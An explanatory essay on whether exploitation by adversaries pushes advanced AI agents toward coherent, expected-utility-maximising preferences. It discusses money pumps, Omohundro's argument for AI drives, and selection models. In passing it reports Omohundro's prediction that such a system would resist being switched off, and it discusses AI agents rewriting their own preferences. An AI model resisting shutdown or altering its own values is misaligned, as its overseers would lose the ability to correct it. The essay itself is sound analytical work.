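# Does selection by adversaries make advanced AI agents' preferences coherent?

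## What are coherent preferences, and how can an adversary exploit their absence?

Decision theorists call an agent's preferences coherent when a single scale of value can account for all of them. An agent with incoherent preferences can accept a series of trades, each of which appeals to it at the time, and end up with less than it started with and nothing in return. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk to AI researchers, Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that competitors profit from such weaknesses and so push people and animals towards rationality. He predicted that an AI system that could inspect and rewrite itself would go further. It matters whether he was right, because he also expected such a machine to fight anyone who tried to switch it off, even if all it wanted was to win at chess. Judging his argument requires some terms from economics and philosophy, many of which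 date from the 1940s and 1950s.

### Preferences and the four axioms

A preference here is a disposition to choose, so an agent prefers A to B if it would take A when it could have either. The philosopher Adam Bales uses this definition in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) because he wants to predict what AI systems will do, and it lets him leave open whether they have minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another, which explains the agent's choice.

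The options can be plain outcomes, such as a cup of tea, or lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent's preferences are coherent if they satisfy four axioms.

1. Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A passenger who has no favourite between the window and the aisle will take whichever seat comes with a free biscuit.
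2. Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Someone who takes tea over coffee and coffee over water also takes tea over water.
3. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever it gets otherwise. Someone who prefers apple pie to cheesecake would rather have a raffle ticket for the pie, so long as the odds and the consolation prize are the same.
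4. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough. People cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, although there is a tiny chance that a car will kill them.

Completeness is a substantive requirement even when preferences are dispositions to choose. An agent with two options will end up with one of them, but it may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. Suppose someone cannot decide between working as a nurse and working as a carpenter. If she were indifferent, an extra ten pounds a year on the carpenter's wage would settle it, as the biscuit does for the passenger. If the raise leaves her just as undecided, she has a gap in her preferences. Many philosophers think rationality permits such gaps, and they dispute whether an adversary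 can exploit them.

### What the theorem proves

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a mathematician and an economist, showed in the 1940s what the four axioms amount to when taken together. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries that one can build from them. An agent's preferences over those lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function $u$, which gives each outcome a number called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

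$$EU(L)=\sum_k p_k\,u(O_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that lottery $L$ gives to outcome $O_k$. The formula multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. An agent whose choices fit this formula is an expected utility maximiser.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how utilities are assigned with a holidaymaker who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If she likes a guaranteed trip to Bangkok exactly as much as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The end points are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has a utility of 4, and the new numbers describe the same choices. She need not have any of these numbers in mind. Similarly, Bales takes the claim about AI to be only that a system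 behaves as if it maximised expected utility, whatever its internal workings.

An agent that breaks an axiom fits no such function. The French economist Maurice Allais found a famous example in the early 1950s, which runs as follows in the Encyclopedia's version. One ticket in a hundred will win. In a first choice, a person can have 2,400 dollars for certain, or else a gamble that pays 2,500 on 33 of the tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. In a second choice, she can have 2,400 dollars on 34 tickets or 2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the 2,500-dollar gamble in the second. For an expected utility maximiser, the first of these preferences requires (after subtracting $0.66\,u(2400)$ from both sides)

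$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and the second requires the same inequality with the sign reversed. No utility function can satisfy both. The axiom these people break is independence: 66 of the tickets pay the same whichever option they pick, and those tickets ought to make no difference.

The theorem connects two descriptions of an agent, one in terms of axioms and one in terms of a utility function. It doesn't establish whether any real person, animal or machine fits either description, or what happens to an agent that fits neither, and nothing in it concerns trades, losses or opponents. Writers on AI have often missed this. *AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong post that examines Omohundro's argument, describes the theorem as showing that any decision process other than expected utility maximisation "will be exploitable by other agents or by the environments". Omohundro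 attributed much the same conclusion to the theorem in his talk.

According to Bales, the theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility. It does not show that violating an axiom leads to a loss, which requires a separate argument for each axiom.

### A money pump with numbers

Such an argument describes a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but end in a sure loss by the agent's own preferences. The simplest kind exploits preferences that run in a circle, which violates transitivity.

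Circular preferences can arise from ordinary tastes. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) imagines a coffee drinker who has a sweet tooth but prefers less sugar when she cannot taste the difference. Cups A, B and C contain one, two and three lumps of sugar. She cannot tell A from B or B from C, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But she can taste that C is sweeter than A, so she prefers C to A.

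Suppose that she will pay 1 unit of money for any swap to a cup she prefers, and that she starts with cup A and 100 units. A trader who knows her tastes can then offer her these swaps:

| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and 1 unit | C | 99 |
| 2 | C and 1 unit | B | 98 |
| 3 | B and 1 unit | A | 97 |

She is back with the cup she began with and is 3 units poorer. Her preferences haven't changed, so the trader can offer her C again. At 3 units a round, her 100 units last 33 full rounds, with 1 unit left to begin another.

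The trader has told no lies, and she wanted every swap she made. If she had ranked A above B above C, the same trader would have got nothing from her while she held A, and at most 2 units if she had started with C. Any other ranking would also have limited her losses. With three options and a strict preference within each pair, there are eight possible patterns, of which six are rankings and two are circles. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online introduction to the subject, makes the same point about pizza toppings, where any of the six rankings protects the eater and the argument gives no reason to prefer pineapple to mushroom.

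The example rests on three assumptions. The first is that each preference is worth a whole unit to her. Gustafsson assumes only that a strict preference comes with some margin, so that she would pay some price, perhaps a very small one. At a hundredth of a unit per swap, the trader would need 3,333 rounds to take almost all her money. The second assumption is that her tastes stay fixed as she grows poorer. The third is that she treats each offer as if it were the last. Someone who foresaw the whole series could stop partway, though Gustafsson has designed other series that exploit an agent who looks ahead.

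A Dutch book exploits incoherent beliefs much as a money pump exploits incoherent preferences. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker can sell him both for $1.20 and pay out only $1 whatever the weather. The buyer's mistake is that his probabilities add up to more than one. His preferences about everything else may be orderly.

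### Exploitable and exploited

The coffee drinker's circular preferences make her exploitable, but she is exploited only if a trader turns up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, people often present such arguments as showing that incoherent beliefs are irrational because they "can (or do) lead to bad consequences". The difference between "can" and "do" matters here, because she might drink coffee all her life and never lose money to her circular preferences if nobody sells swaps between cups. To exploit her, an adversary has to discover the circle, be able to offer the trades, and expect to profit. She has only 100 units to lose, so a trader who would have to spend 120 to learn her tastes has no reason to try.

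An agent can also lose to an opponent for reasons unrelated to incoherence. Gustafsson accepts a money pump as evidence of irrationality only if the agent knows the whole set-up in advance, because anyone can lose to a person who knows more. Deception and threats also work on coherent agents, so the buyer of a car with a hidden fault or the victim of a mugging may have fully coherent preferences.

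Circular preferences can also cause losses without an opponent. Omohundro describes a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He therefore goes from Memphis to Chicago, then to New York, and back to Memphis, using up time and energy without ever improving his position by his own values. Arbital makes a similar point about the penny that the pizza eater loses through a circular preference. The penny can just as well stand for time, which nobody else gains when someone wastes it going in circles.

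Omohundro counts a system as exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values. This definition covers both the traveller and the coffee drinker, which makes it too broad for a claim about adversaries. "Exploitation" is best kept for cases in which somebody gains. Nobody planned the traveller's circular route or is looking for more people like him. The trader, by contrast, has a motive to search for circular preferences, keep each victim trading, and try the same trick on the next customer. If travellers learn to stop driving in circles because petrol is expensive, adversaries did not cause that change.

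### Reason, force and prediction

Philosophers mostly use money pumps to argue that an agent's preferences are irrational. In Gustafsson's example, a professor with circular preferences pays his dean 20 dollars for each of three changes of contract and ends up with the contract he was first offered, 60 dollars poorer. The argument works even if no such dean exists, because it only requires a possible situation in which an otherwise rational agent with those preferences would pay for something he could have kept for free. The pump gives the professor a reason to change his preferences, or at least a sign that something is wrong with them.

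Whether adversaries make AI agents coherent is an empirical question about what happens to agents and what future machines will be like, so a proof that circular preferences are irrational would not answer it.

Part of the question is whether money pumps make a population of agents more coherent. If traders find agents with exploitable preferences and take their money, those agents may go bankrupt, die out or change their ways, leaving a population that is more coherent on average. Omohundro has this in mind when he says that both economics and evolution make agents more rational. For this to happen, the adversaries must actually exist, not just be possible, and the losses they inflict must affect which agents survive, which ones others copy, or how agents later behave. This process won't remove cyclic preferences that nobody exploits, however irrational they may be.

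Bales examines an argument that starts from the work people will put into making advanced AI competent. Being exploitable is a form of incompetence, so this work should remove exploitable preferences, and one could then predict the finished system's behaviour by treating it as an expected utility maximiser. Bales thinks this simple version fails. But a prediction of this kind doesn't strictly require rivals, or even one trader who has actually exploited the system. Its developers might remove the weakness during training, or, as Omohundro expected, the system might find and repair a cycle in its own preferences before anyone exploits it.

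## What is the argument that adversaries make agents coherent?

Omohundro set out the argument in three talks, at the Singularity Summit in September 2007, at Stanford in October, and at the AGI-08 conference in March 2008. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* gives the argument of the first talk at greater length, and *The Basic AI Drives* does the same for the last. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build software that could understand and rewrite itself, and he wanted to know what any such system would become, whether it began as a neural network, a theorem prover or something else. In all three talks he answered that it would become an expected utility maximiser, but he gave different reasons, and adversaries matter much more in the last talk than in the other two.

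### The bird and the bumper

We can't reliably predict what a machine will do from a list of axioms, because nothing forces the machine to obey them. Omohundro, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argues that agents have a reason to obey them, because an agent that breaks them has what he calls a vulnerability, which wastes its resources. These resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). An agent uses them for anything it wants to do, so even an agent with no interest in money has something to lose.

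He finds that agents can be vulnerable in three kinds of choice. When an agent knows what each option will bring, circular preferences make it vulnerable. When it knows only the odds, as in roulette, or has to estimate them, as in a horse race, it can be vulnerable to a Dutch book. He says that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as an expected utility maximiser.

One of Omohundro's examples is a male bird that mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival and flew at it to chase it out of its territory. The reflection flew back at the bird instead of fleeing. The bird kept this up for hours and returned every day for a month, although the fights didn't help it survive or reproduce.

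Omohundro argues that the bird's ancestors didn't live among cars, so evolution had not selected against attacking bumpers. If the species had evolved in a world full of such cars, males that ignored bumpers would have outbred males that spent their days fighting them. He says evolution pushes animals towards rationality, but only "in the situations that actually occur", and can leave all sorts of other weaknesses in place. He explains human irrationality the same way, arguing that the experiments in which people behave irrationally always put them in situations that were rare while humans evolved.

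The story illustrates that claim about evolution, but it contains no adversary, because nobody gained from the bird's attacks. It may not show incoherence either. Omohundro blames the bird's preferences, but a bird can coherently prefer expelling a rival to feeding. This bird's problem was that it mistook its reflection for a rival, and a month of evidence failed to correct that belief. An expected utility maximiser with the same belief and the same dislike of rivals would also have attacked the bumper.

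### From present threats to possible ones

In his AGI-08 talk, Omohundro emphasises the role of adversaries. He argues that anyone who can take money from an irrational agent has a reason to look for one, and that competing species likewise gain by discovering and exploiting irrational behaviour in each other. Losses then push the exploited traders towards rationality, and natural selection does the same to animals.

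His prediction about AI depends on a contrast between competition and self-improvement. Economics and evolution "can only put pressures on behaviors which competitors are currently exploiting". A system that examines its own structure can also consider weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and it has an incentive to remove them. For example, a self-improving bird would have considered how it would react to a mirror before encountering one.

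The word "only" in that quotation is too strong, as the bird example shows. In a world full of bumpers, birds that attacked them would have left fewer offspring even if no competitor exploited this weakness. A safer claim is that evolution acts on weaknesses that have already reduced the number of offspring, whether or not an adversary was involved.

Omohundro adds a condition, which is that the system will remove a weakness if doing so is not too expensive. Suppose it expects to meet a capable adversary with probability $p$, would lose $L$ if it did, and could repair the weakness at a cost of $c$. Repair is worthwhile when

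$$pL > c$$

A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 units justifies spending up to 10 units on the repair. An evolving population can't make this calculation, and changes only after some of its members have suffered the loss. A self-improving system can act beforehand, but it has to estimate $p$ and $L$, and looking for weaknesses also uses resources, so it can't be expected to examine literally "all possible vulnerabilities", although Omohundro says it will. *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) makes a similar point about deliberation: at some stage, acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further about how to act. By the same reasoning, a system should stop looking for weaknesses once the search uses more resources than it is likely to save. Omohundro's own premises therefore imply that the system will have few weaknesses with large expected losses,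 but may still have many with small ones.

The Stanford talk also contains a version of the argument that needs no adversary. Self-improving systems will come as close as they can to rationality, Omohundro says there, because that makes them most efficient. He imagines a machine that has to divide a fixed amount of space $S$ between two programs. Each program runs faster with more space, though the gains shrink as it gets more. If the first program gets $s$, the total running time is

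$$T_1(s)+T_2(S-s)$$

The total running time is lowest when $T_1'(s)=T_2'(S-s)$, so that an extra kilobyte would speed up both programs by the same amount. Suppose moving a kilobyte from the first program to the second would speed up the second by 3 milliseconds and slow the first by 1. The machine wastes 2 milliseconds on every run until it moves the kilobyte, and it can discover this by timing itself. Nobody else gains the wasted time, so if machines become coherent through savings like these, adversaries are not the cause.

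### The argument in numbered steps

With adversaries at the centre, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Adversaries profit from incoherence. To test this, one has to ask which axioms an agent must satisfy to resist exploitation, because nobody profits from a violation that nobody can exploit.
2. Selection removes what adversaries exploit. This is true only under certain conditions, and it would fail if adversaries sometimes favoured distorted or unpredictable preferences.
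3. This selection explains why humans and other animals are partly coherent. The evidence must show how coherent they are, and whether adversaries made them so.
4. Advanced AI agents will face similar selection, or will anticipate it. Whether they will face it depends on how people train, sell and attack them. Whether they will anticipate it depends on whether an agent would repair its own preferences before anyone exploits them.
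5. Advanced AI agents will therefore be more coherent than humans. The behaviour of today's AI agents, and the ways in which people exploit them, offer an early check on this conclusion.

The claim about humans and animals serves as a precedent for the prediction about AI, since a process that has made one kind of agent more coherent might do the same to another. If people became partly coherent by avoiding waste, and adversaries had little to do with it, the argument would lose this precedent, but the prediction could still be correct.

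The fourth premise joins two claims with an "or", and one supports the conclusion better than the other. If AI agents only face the kind of selection that animals faced, we should expect them to have the kind of coherence that animals have, with weaknesses remaining wherever no adversary has attacked yet. Making agents more coherent than humans requires either much stronger selection or anticipation, and Omohundro relies on anticipation.

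He also mentions an awkward case, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict may gain by coming to value retribution, even retribution that does it serious harm, and letting its opponent know. Such an agent can still be an expected utility maximiser that values revenge among other things. Adversaries have changed what it wants without making its preferences more coherent.

### Three ways to make an agent coherent

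How could a mathematical argument affect an AI system at all? Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, remarks that such arguments won't "fly in from the platonic realm and reshape irrational creatures". They describe incentives, and she names three routes by which those incentives could make agents more coherent:

- The agent itself has a reason to reform its incoherent preferences.
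- The processes that produce the agent, such as deliberate design or selection for success, have a reason to make it more coherent.
- Coherent agents have some advantage in competition with incoherent ones.

Omohundro's self-improving system reforms itself, while his examples of traders and competing species involve competition. He says little in the talks about the people who build AI systems.

Grace gives the example of an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It agrees to a 7-dollar upgrade that adds morning classes, then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays 6 dollars a week and can't attend the classes that the upgrade added. If the program wants its user to have a membership, a better membership, and money, but weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, it is giving money away for nothing. It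 prefers money to nothing, so it has a reason to change, and its makers and user have the same reason to change it. The gym is the adversary in this example because it profits from the program's inconsistency.

She wrote the post as a reply to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had argued that we can't infer anything about an agent's behaviour from its coherence, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that lies twitching on the ground is an expected utility maximiser if it assigns a utility of 1 to those twitches and 0 to everything else. If every possible sequence of actions counts as coherent, a force towards coherence doesn't seem to favour any particular behaviour.

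Grace answers that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences as well as its actions. The gym purchases would be coherent if the program liked agreeing to things. But if the program wants its user to have money, the purchases are a mistake, and correcting that mistake will change what it buys. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but we would expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the disagreement.

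Her answer seems right, and it is compatible with treating preferences as dispositions to choose. Dispositions cover choices an agent has never faced. If the program would choose to pay 5 dollars rather than 6 for the evening membership when offered both prices, then its purchases conflict with its preferences, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits those purchases.

Grace claims only that there is a force towards coherence, and she doesn't know how strong it is. It hasn't made humans fully coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, since people still make the choices Allais described. She is wary of inferring much from this, because well-designed computers have done things that took humans ages of biological and cultural evolution. The strength of the force also depends on how hard it is for an agent to change. Other forces may have worked against coherence in humans,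 for instance if hypocrisy benefits social animals.

She works out only the case in which agents reform themselves, and expects the other two to be similar. She assumes that an incoherent agent would want to reform, though she says in a note that this isn't clear to her. Omohundro's prediction depends on that assumption more than on any other.

Developers also want agents to serve their purposes, which is different from wanting them to be coherent. In another of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay 13 dollars for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for 15 because it is Tuesday. An AI that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays may be coherent, but you would still want to change it. Developers will often remove incoherence, but sometimes they will replace one coherent set of preferences with another.

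### Selection theorems and random reflexes

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed looking for selection theorems, his term for theorems about which kinds of agents selection will favour across a broad class of environments. A money pump by itself shows only that certain agents can lose resources. Adding a process that favours agents that keep their resources, such as evolution or machine learning, lets us predict which agents will remain.

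Shah summarised the proposal and doubted that its prediction clearly follows for humans. Many coherence arguments assume an agent without internal state, such as memory, but humans have internal state. An agent that remembers what it has already turned down can refuse a trade that it would otherwise accept. Wentworth pointed out that agents produced by machine learning often have internal state too, so the same difficulty applies to them. Shah also thinks that coherence arguments need an extra assumption, for instance that there is some resource the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. Without such an assumption, behaviour that looks wasteful may be what the agent prefers, as when someone uses petrol to drive in a circle because he enjoys driving.

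In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the character who speaks for Wentworth says that a system acts like an agent if you can't pump resources out of it. The other character would add "with respect to you". This qualification also limits the argument about adversaries, because they can only punish incoherence in the things they trade. A coffee dealer may rid his customers of circular preferences about coffee while leaving their preferences about tea unchanged.

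The LessWrong post *Agency and Coherence*, which its author labels "spitballing", describes how selection might produce coherent agents from nothing. It begins with a population of replicators with random reflexes. Each reflex turns one local situation into another whenever the replicator encounters the first. Some replicators endlessly turn A into B, B into C, and C back into A. Others reach a situation by an unreliable route when a more reliable one exists. A few never undo their own work, and if the situation they bring about helps them reproduce, selection favours them.

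A simplified version shows how rare those few would be. Let there be $n$ situations, and suppose that a replicator responds to each one either by leaving it alone or by turning it into one of the others, with all $n$ responses equally likely. The fraction of replicators that never go round in circles is

$$\frac{(n+1)^{n-1}}{n^n}$$

With three situations, 16 of the 27 possible sets of reflexes contain no circle. With ten situations the share is about 24 per cent, and with a hundred it is less than 3 per cent. In a complicated world, almost every random set of reflexes contains a circle, so selection has a lot to remove. The model explains how selection could remove circles, but an agent without them may still violate other axioms, such as independence and completeness, which the model does not cover.

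The process described so far involves no adversaries. In an inanimate environment, an incoherent replicator loses only when it happens to encounter a situation where its incoherence harms it. Once this non-adversarial selection has produced coherent replicators, they can seek out incoherent ones and exploit them, which makes incoherence much more harmful. Adversaries therefore speed up a process that was already under way.

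The post applies this to machine learning. Developers generally train a model on its own, adjusting it little by little to improve its performance. This puts some pressure on the model to have coherent reflexes, but less than it would face among scheming, coherent rivals. The post adds that enough of this weaker pressure might have the same effect.

A reader objected that the benefits of coherence have to outweigh the resources it uses. The reader compared an agent that never makes an incoherent step and takes 1 unit of time per step with one that errs on 1 per cent of steps but takes only 0.99 units per step. According to the reader, the careless agent wins on average at depths of up to 68 steps. This number appears to come from the careless agent's chance of making no mistakes, which is $0.99^{68}\approx 0.505$ after 68 steps and falls below one half at the 69th. The reader accepts that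 the calculation no longer applies when a coherent agent is there to exploit the mistakes. But the coherent agent has to evolve first, and it may have to do so in a population where faster, careless agents are winning.

### Does the story carry over to AI?

Several readers discussed this question in the comments on Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which argues that no theorem shows what Omohundro and others thought the expected utility theorem showed. A commenter called keith_wynroe asked how strongly money pumps count even against circular preferences. Being pumped is bad for an agent because it also has a preference against paying to end up where it started. These preferences conflict, so one has to change, but an agent that can edit its own preferences might keep the circular ones and drop its objection to paying.

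Another commenter replied that money pumps are compelling as "engineering/security/survival arguments", whatever they imply about which preferences are permissible. On this view, money pumps identify properties that preferences need to remain stable among adversaries. The commenter distinguished this from the question of which properties are sufficient for stability, and possibly from questions about self-modification.

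keith_wynroe agreed that there was something empirical in this. There is an obvious story in which an adversarial environment selected for partial coherence in humans. But keith_wynroe saw no comparable pressure on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One could assume that such systems would modify themselves in anticipation of adversaries, but that "kinda begs the question".

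A further reply tried to make the argument without adversaries. An agent with circular preferences about being near apples, bananas and carrots might walk between them forever if it found all three in one room, wasting its time and energy. The commenter then conceded that this reply also assumed what it set out to show, because the agent could come to enjoy the walk, and its time and energy would then not be wasted. However, an agent that is content to use its time, energy and materials this way is less of a worry to others, since it competes less strongly for what they want.

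That last observation helps the selection argument more than the commenter claimed. If an agent edits itself to enjoy paying the trader, its own preferences give no grounds for criticizing it, but it still runs out of money. Where survival depends on money, it will disappear just as surely as an agent that minded paying. The money pump therefore fails as a criticism of this agent's rationality but still works as a prediction about which agents last. The prediction requires adversaries and a process of selection, and keith_wynroe doubted whether AI systems will face them. Whether the appeal to self-modification is circular depends on what an incoherent agent would want to repair.

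Another comment in the same discussion describes two agents in a simulated world, both of which are made more intelligent. One maximises expected utility. The other doesn't, but has a policy that seems to protect it from money pumps. The comment raises the question of how the first agent would defeat the second. This is hard to answer for anyone who expects adversaries to produce full coherence, because adversaries have no reason to attack an agent they can't exploit. The expected utility maximiser would need some other advantage.

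Thornley accepted in the comments that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something very close to an expected utility maximiser. He was mainly disputing the idea that a powerful agent that did not start out as one would probably become one later because of money pumps. He therefore rejects Omohundro's mechanism but allows that Omohundro may be right about the result.

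In 2024 keith_wynroe raised related doubts in comments on Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) (collected in *All of keith_wynroe's Comments + Replies*). Wentworth's older view was that future systems will use resources efficiently because developers care about those resources, can easily measure their use, and will train the systems to use them efficiently. keith_wynroe agreed that training would constrain a system's preferences a lot, but saw a "huge step" from there to a system that optimises for those resources. An agent might always prefer more money to less, other things being equal, without having a fixed rate for trading money for safety or time.

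Wentworth had by then largely moved to a different argument. A system that makes and carries out long-term plans puts a lot of optimisation into parts of the world far from it in space or time. To do that, he says, it must behave roughly as if it were maximising a utility function over those parts. If he is right, coherence comes with the ability to carry out long-term plans, whether or not anyone has tried to exploit the system.

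## Under what conditions does selection remove exploitable preferences?

Suppose that half the people in a town have circular preferences like the coffee drinker's, and that some traders there know how to profit from them. One would expect circular preferences to become rarer over time, but this happens only under five conditions:

1. People differ in how exploitable they are. If everyone has the same circular preferences, the traders make everyone poorer and nobody gains on anybody else.
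2. Children inherit the difference, or other people copy it. Bankrupting a man whose odd tastes came from a fever does nothing to the tastes of the next generation.
3. Adversaries exploit the weakness often enough.
4. Each victim loses enough of something that affects survival, reproduction or the chance that others will copy him. A man who loses his savings after his children have grown up may already have passed on his tastes.
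5. Coherence doesn't cost more than it saves.

All selection requires variation and inheritance. The other three conditions are quantitative, so one can calculate whether a population meets them.

### When chance outweighs selection

Let $p$ be the probability that an adversary exploits an agent during its lifetime. Let $L$ be the share of its fitness (its expected number of surviving offspring) that it then loses, and $c$ the share that coherence would cost it. The advantage of being coherent is

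$$s = pL - c$$

A self-improving system of the kind Omohundro describes would repair itself whenever $s$ is above zero. Natural selection needs a larger $s$, because luck also affects how many offspring an animal leaves, causing random changes that biologists call genetic drift. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* (Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes, 2022) gives the usual rule that selection can't eradicate a harmful gene variant unless its disadvantage exceeds $1/N$ in species that carry one copy of each gene, or $1/(2N)$ in species that carry two, as humans do. Here $N$ is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population in which luck would matter as much as it does in the real one, and it is usually far smaller than the actual population. *The Case for Junk DNA* (Palazzo and Gregory, 2014) puts the historical figure for humans at about 10,000.

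Now suppose that one person in a thousand meets an adversary who pumps him, that this costs him 1 per cent of his fitness, and that coherence is free. Then

$$s = 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001, \qquad \frac{1}{2N} = \frac{1}{20{,}000} = 0.00005$$

The disadvantage is a fifth of the threshold, so chance outweighs selection. If half the gene copies in the population favour circular preferences, chance typically moves that share up or down by about a third of a percentage point in a generation, while selection lowers it by 0.00025 of a percentage point. Selection's small effects can add up because they are always in the same direction, but below the threshold, chance will usually spread the variant to everyone or eliminate it first.

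The result is sensitive to the population size, the encounter rate and the fitness each victim loses. With the same population, selection would begin to work if adversaries pumped more than one person in 200, or if each victim lost more than 5 per cent of their fitness. *Is there still evolution in the human population?* reports estimates of the effective human population from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand, and above 50,000 selection would begin to act on the weakness in the example. The encounter rate is a guess, and there is little evidence to replace it with. *Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016), a blog post, argues that deliberate money pumping is fairly rare outside investment markets because most people one deals with are more or less trying to cooperate. That seems plausible, but the post gives no count.

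If consistent choices require extra time or brain tissue that lowers fitness by just 0.00002, the advantage in the example becomes a disadvantage, and any selection will favour circular preferences.

Learning isn't subject to the same threshold, since a person who notices that he has paid three times for the same cup can change his behavior right away. But he has to meet the trader first, and only one person in a thousand ever does. Imitation isn't much help either, because someone who copies people who seem to be doing well would have to watch about a thousand lives to see one such loss, and other differences in fortune would hide it.

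### Why victims don't disappear

So far the encounter rate has been fixed, but it depends on the number of adversaries, which in turn depends on how many victims they can find. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate this.

Members of one population are either coherent, at a cost $c=1$, or incoherent, at no cost. Members of a second population are either exploiters, who pay $k=2$ to search for a weakness in the person they meet, or honest traders, who don't search. Everyone meets a random member of the other population. When an exploiter meets an incoherent person, the incoherent person loses $L=10$ and the exploiter gains $G=10$. All other meetings have no effect.

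Let $x$ be the share of exploiters among the traders, and $y$ the share of incoherent people among their possible victims. An incoherent person loses $xL$ on average, and a coherent one always pays $c$. An exploiter makes $yG-k$ on average, and an honest trader makes nothing. Neither population has a tendency to change when

$$x=\frac{c}{L}=10\%, \qquad y=\frac{k}{G}=20\%$$

At this point a fifth of the possible victims are still incoherent, and selection no longer works against them. An incoherent person has a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 units, so he loses 1 unit on average, exactly what a coherent person gives up to be safe. If incoherent people became any rarer, exploiters would lose more by searching than they gained from victims and would begin to die out. Incoherent people would then once again lose less on average than coherent people.

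The equilibrium behaves oddly when the numbers change:

| Case | Exploiters | Incoherent people |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10% | 20% |
| Victims lose twice as much ($L=20$) | 5% | 20% |
| Coherence costs half as much ($c=0.5$) | 5% | 20% |
| Search is cheap ($k=0.1$) | 10% | 1% |

In this model, increasing victims' losses or reducing the penalty for coherence lowers the number of exploiters but not the number of incoherent people, because the share of victims depends on what exploiters use up in searching and gain from each success. Easier search lowers that share. An exploiter who uses up 0.1 on each search and gains 10 from each success can survive even if only one person in a hundred is exploitable. Software that could test a stranger's preferences with almost no effort would therefore matter more than software that could take more from each victim. If a search uses up more than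 a victim yields, exploiters vanish, and selection then removes coherence, because coherence still carries a penalty but no longer protects anyone.

The populations needn't settle at the equilibrium. In the simplest replicator dynamics, each type grows in proportion to how much better it does than the average of its population, so

$$\dot{x}=x(1-x)(Gy-k), \qquad \dot{y}=y(1-y)(c-Lx)$$

Along any path that these equations produce, the quantity

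$$x^{c}(1-x)^{L-c}\,y^{k}(1-y)^{G-k}$$

stays constant. This makes every path a closed loop around the equilibrium. Suppose that half the victims' population is incoherent at first and a tenth of the traders are exploiters. Exploiters do well and multiply until they make up 37 per cent of traders. By then incoherent people are dying out fast, and they fall to under 4 per cent. The exploiters starve and dwindle to 0.6 per cent, incoherence becomes safe, and the cycle repeats. Averaged over a full loop, the shares are still 10 and 20 per cent.

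A researcher who measured coherence in such a population only once could draw the wrong conclusion about adversaries. Shortly after a wave of exploitation, nearly every agent would look coherent and exploiters would be hard to find. Later, half the population would look incoherent, even though exploiters had nearly eliminated incoherence not long before.

The model includes only one exploitable weakness, and its victims never learn. It also assumes that a victim loses the same amount no matter how many exploiters there are, which is often false in markets.

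### What markets select for

Economists had a version of the selection argument long before Omohundro. In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that the firms that survive competition are those that happen to make profits, so they can look like skilled calculators even if they were lucky or copied another firm. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) traces the version about financial markets to Milton Friedman in 1953. Under this version, called the market selection hypothesis, traders who forecast badly either learn or lose their wealth to those who forecast well, and eventually only the good forecasters affect prices.

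The market selection hypothesis, which holds that markets drive out traders with inaccurate beliefs, is true in some models. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that in economies where total consumption has an upper limit, only the traders whose beliefs are closest to the true probabilities survive. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) found that in complete markets, where people can buy a claim on every possible event, a consumer's survival depends only on their beliefs and how much they discount the future, not on their attitude to risk. When markets are incomplete, attitudes to risk can matter, and the hypothesis fails.

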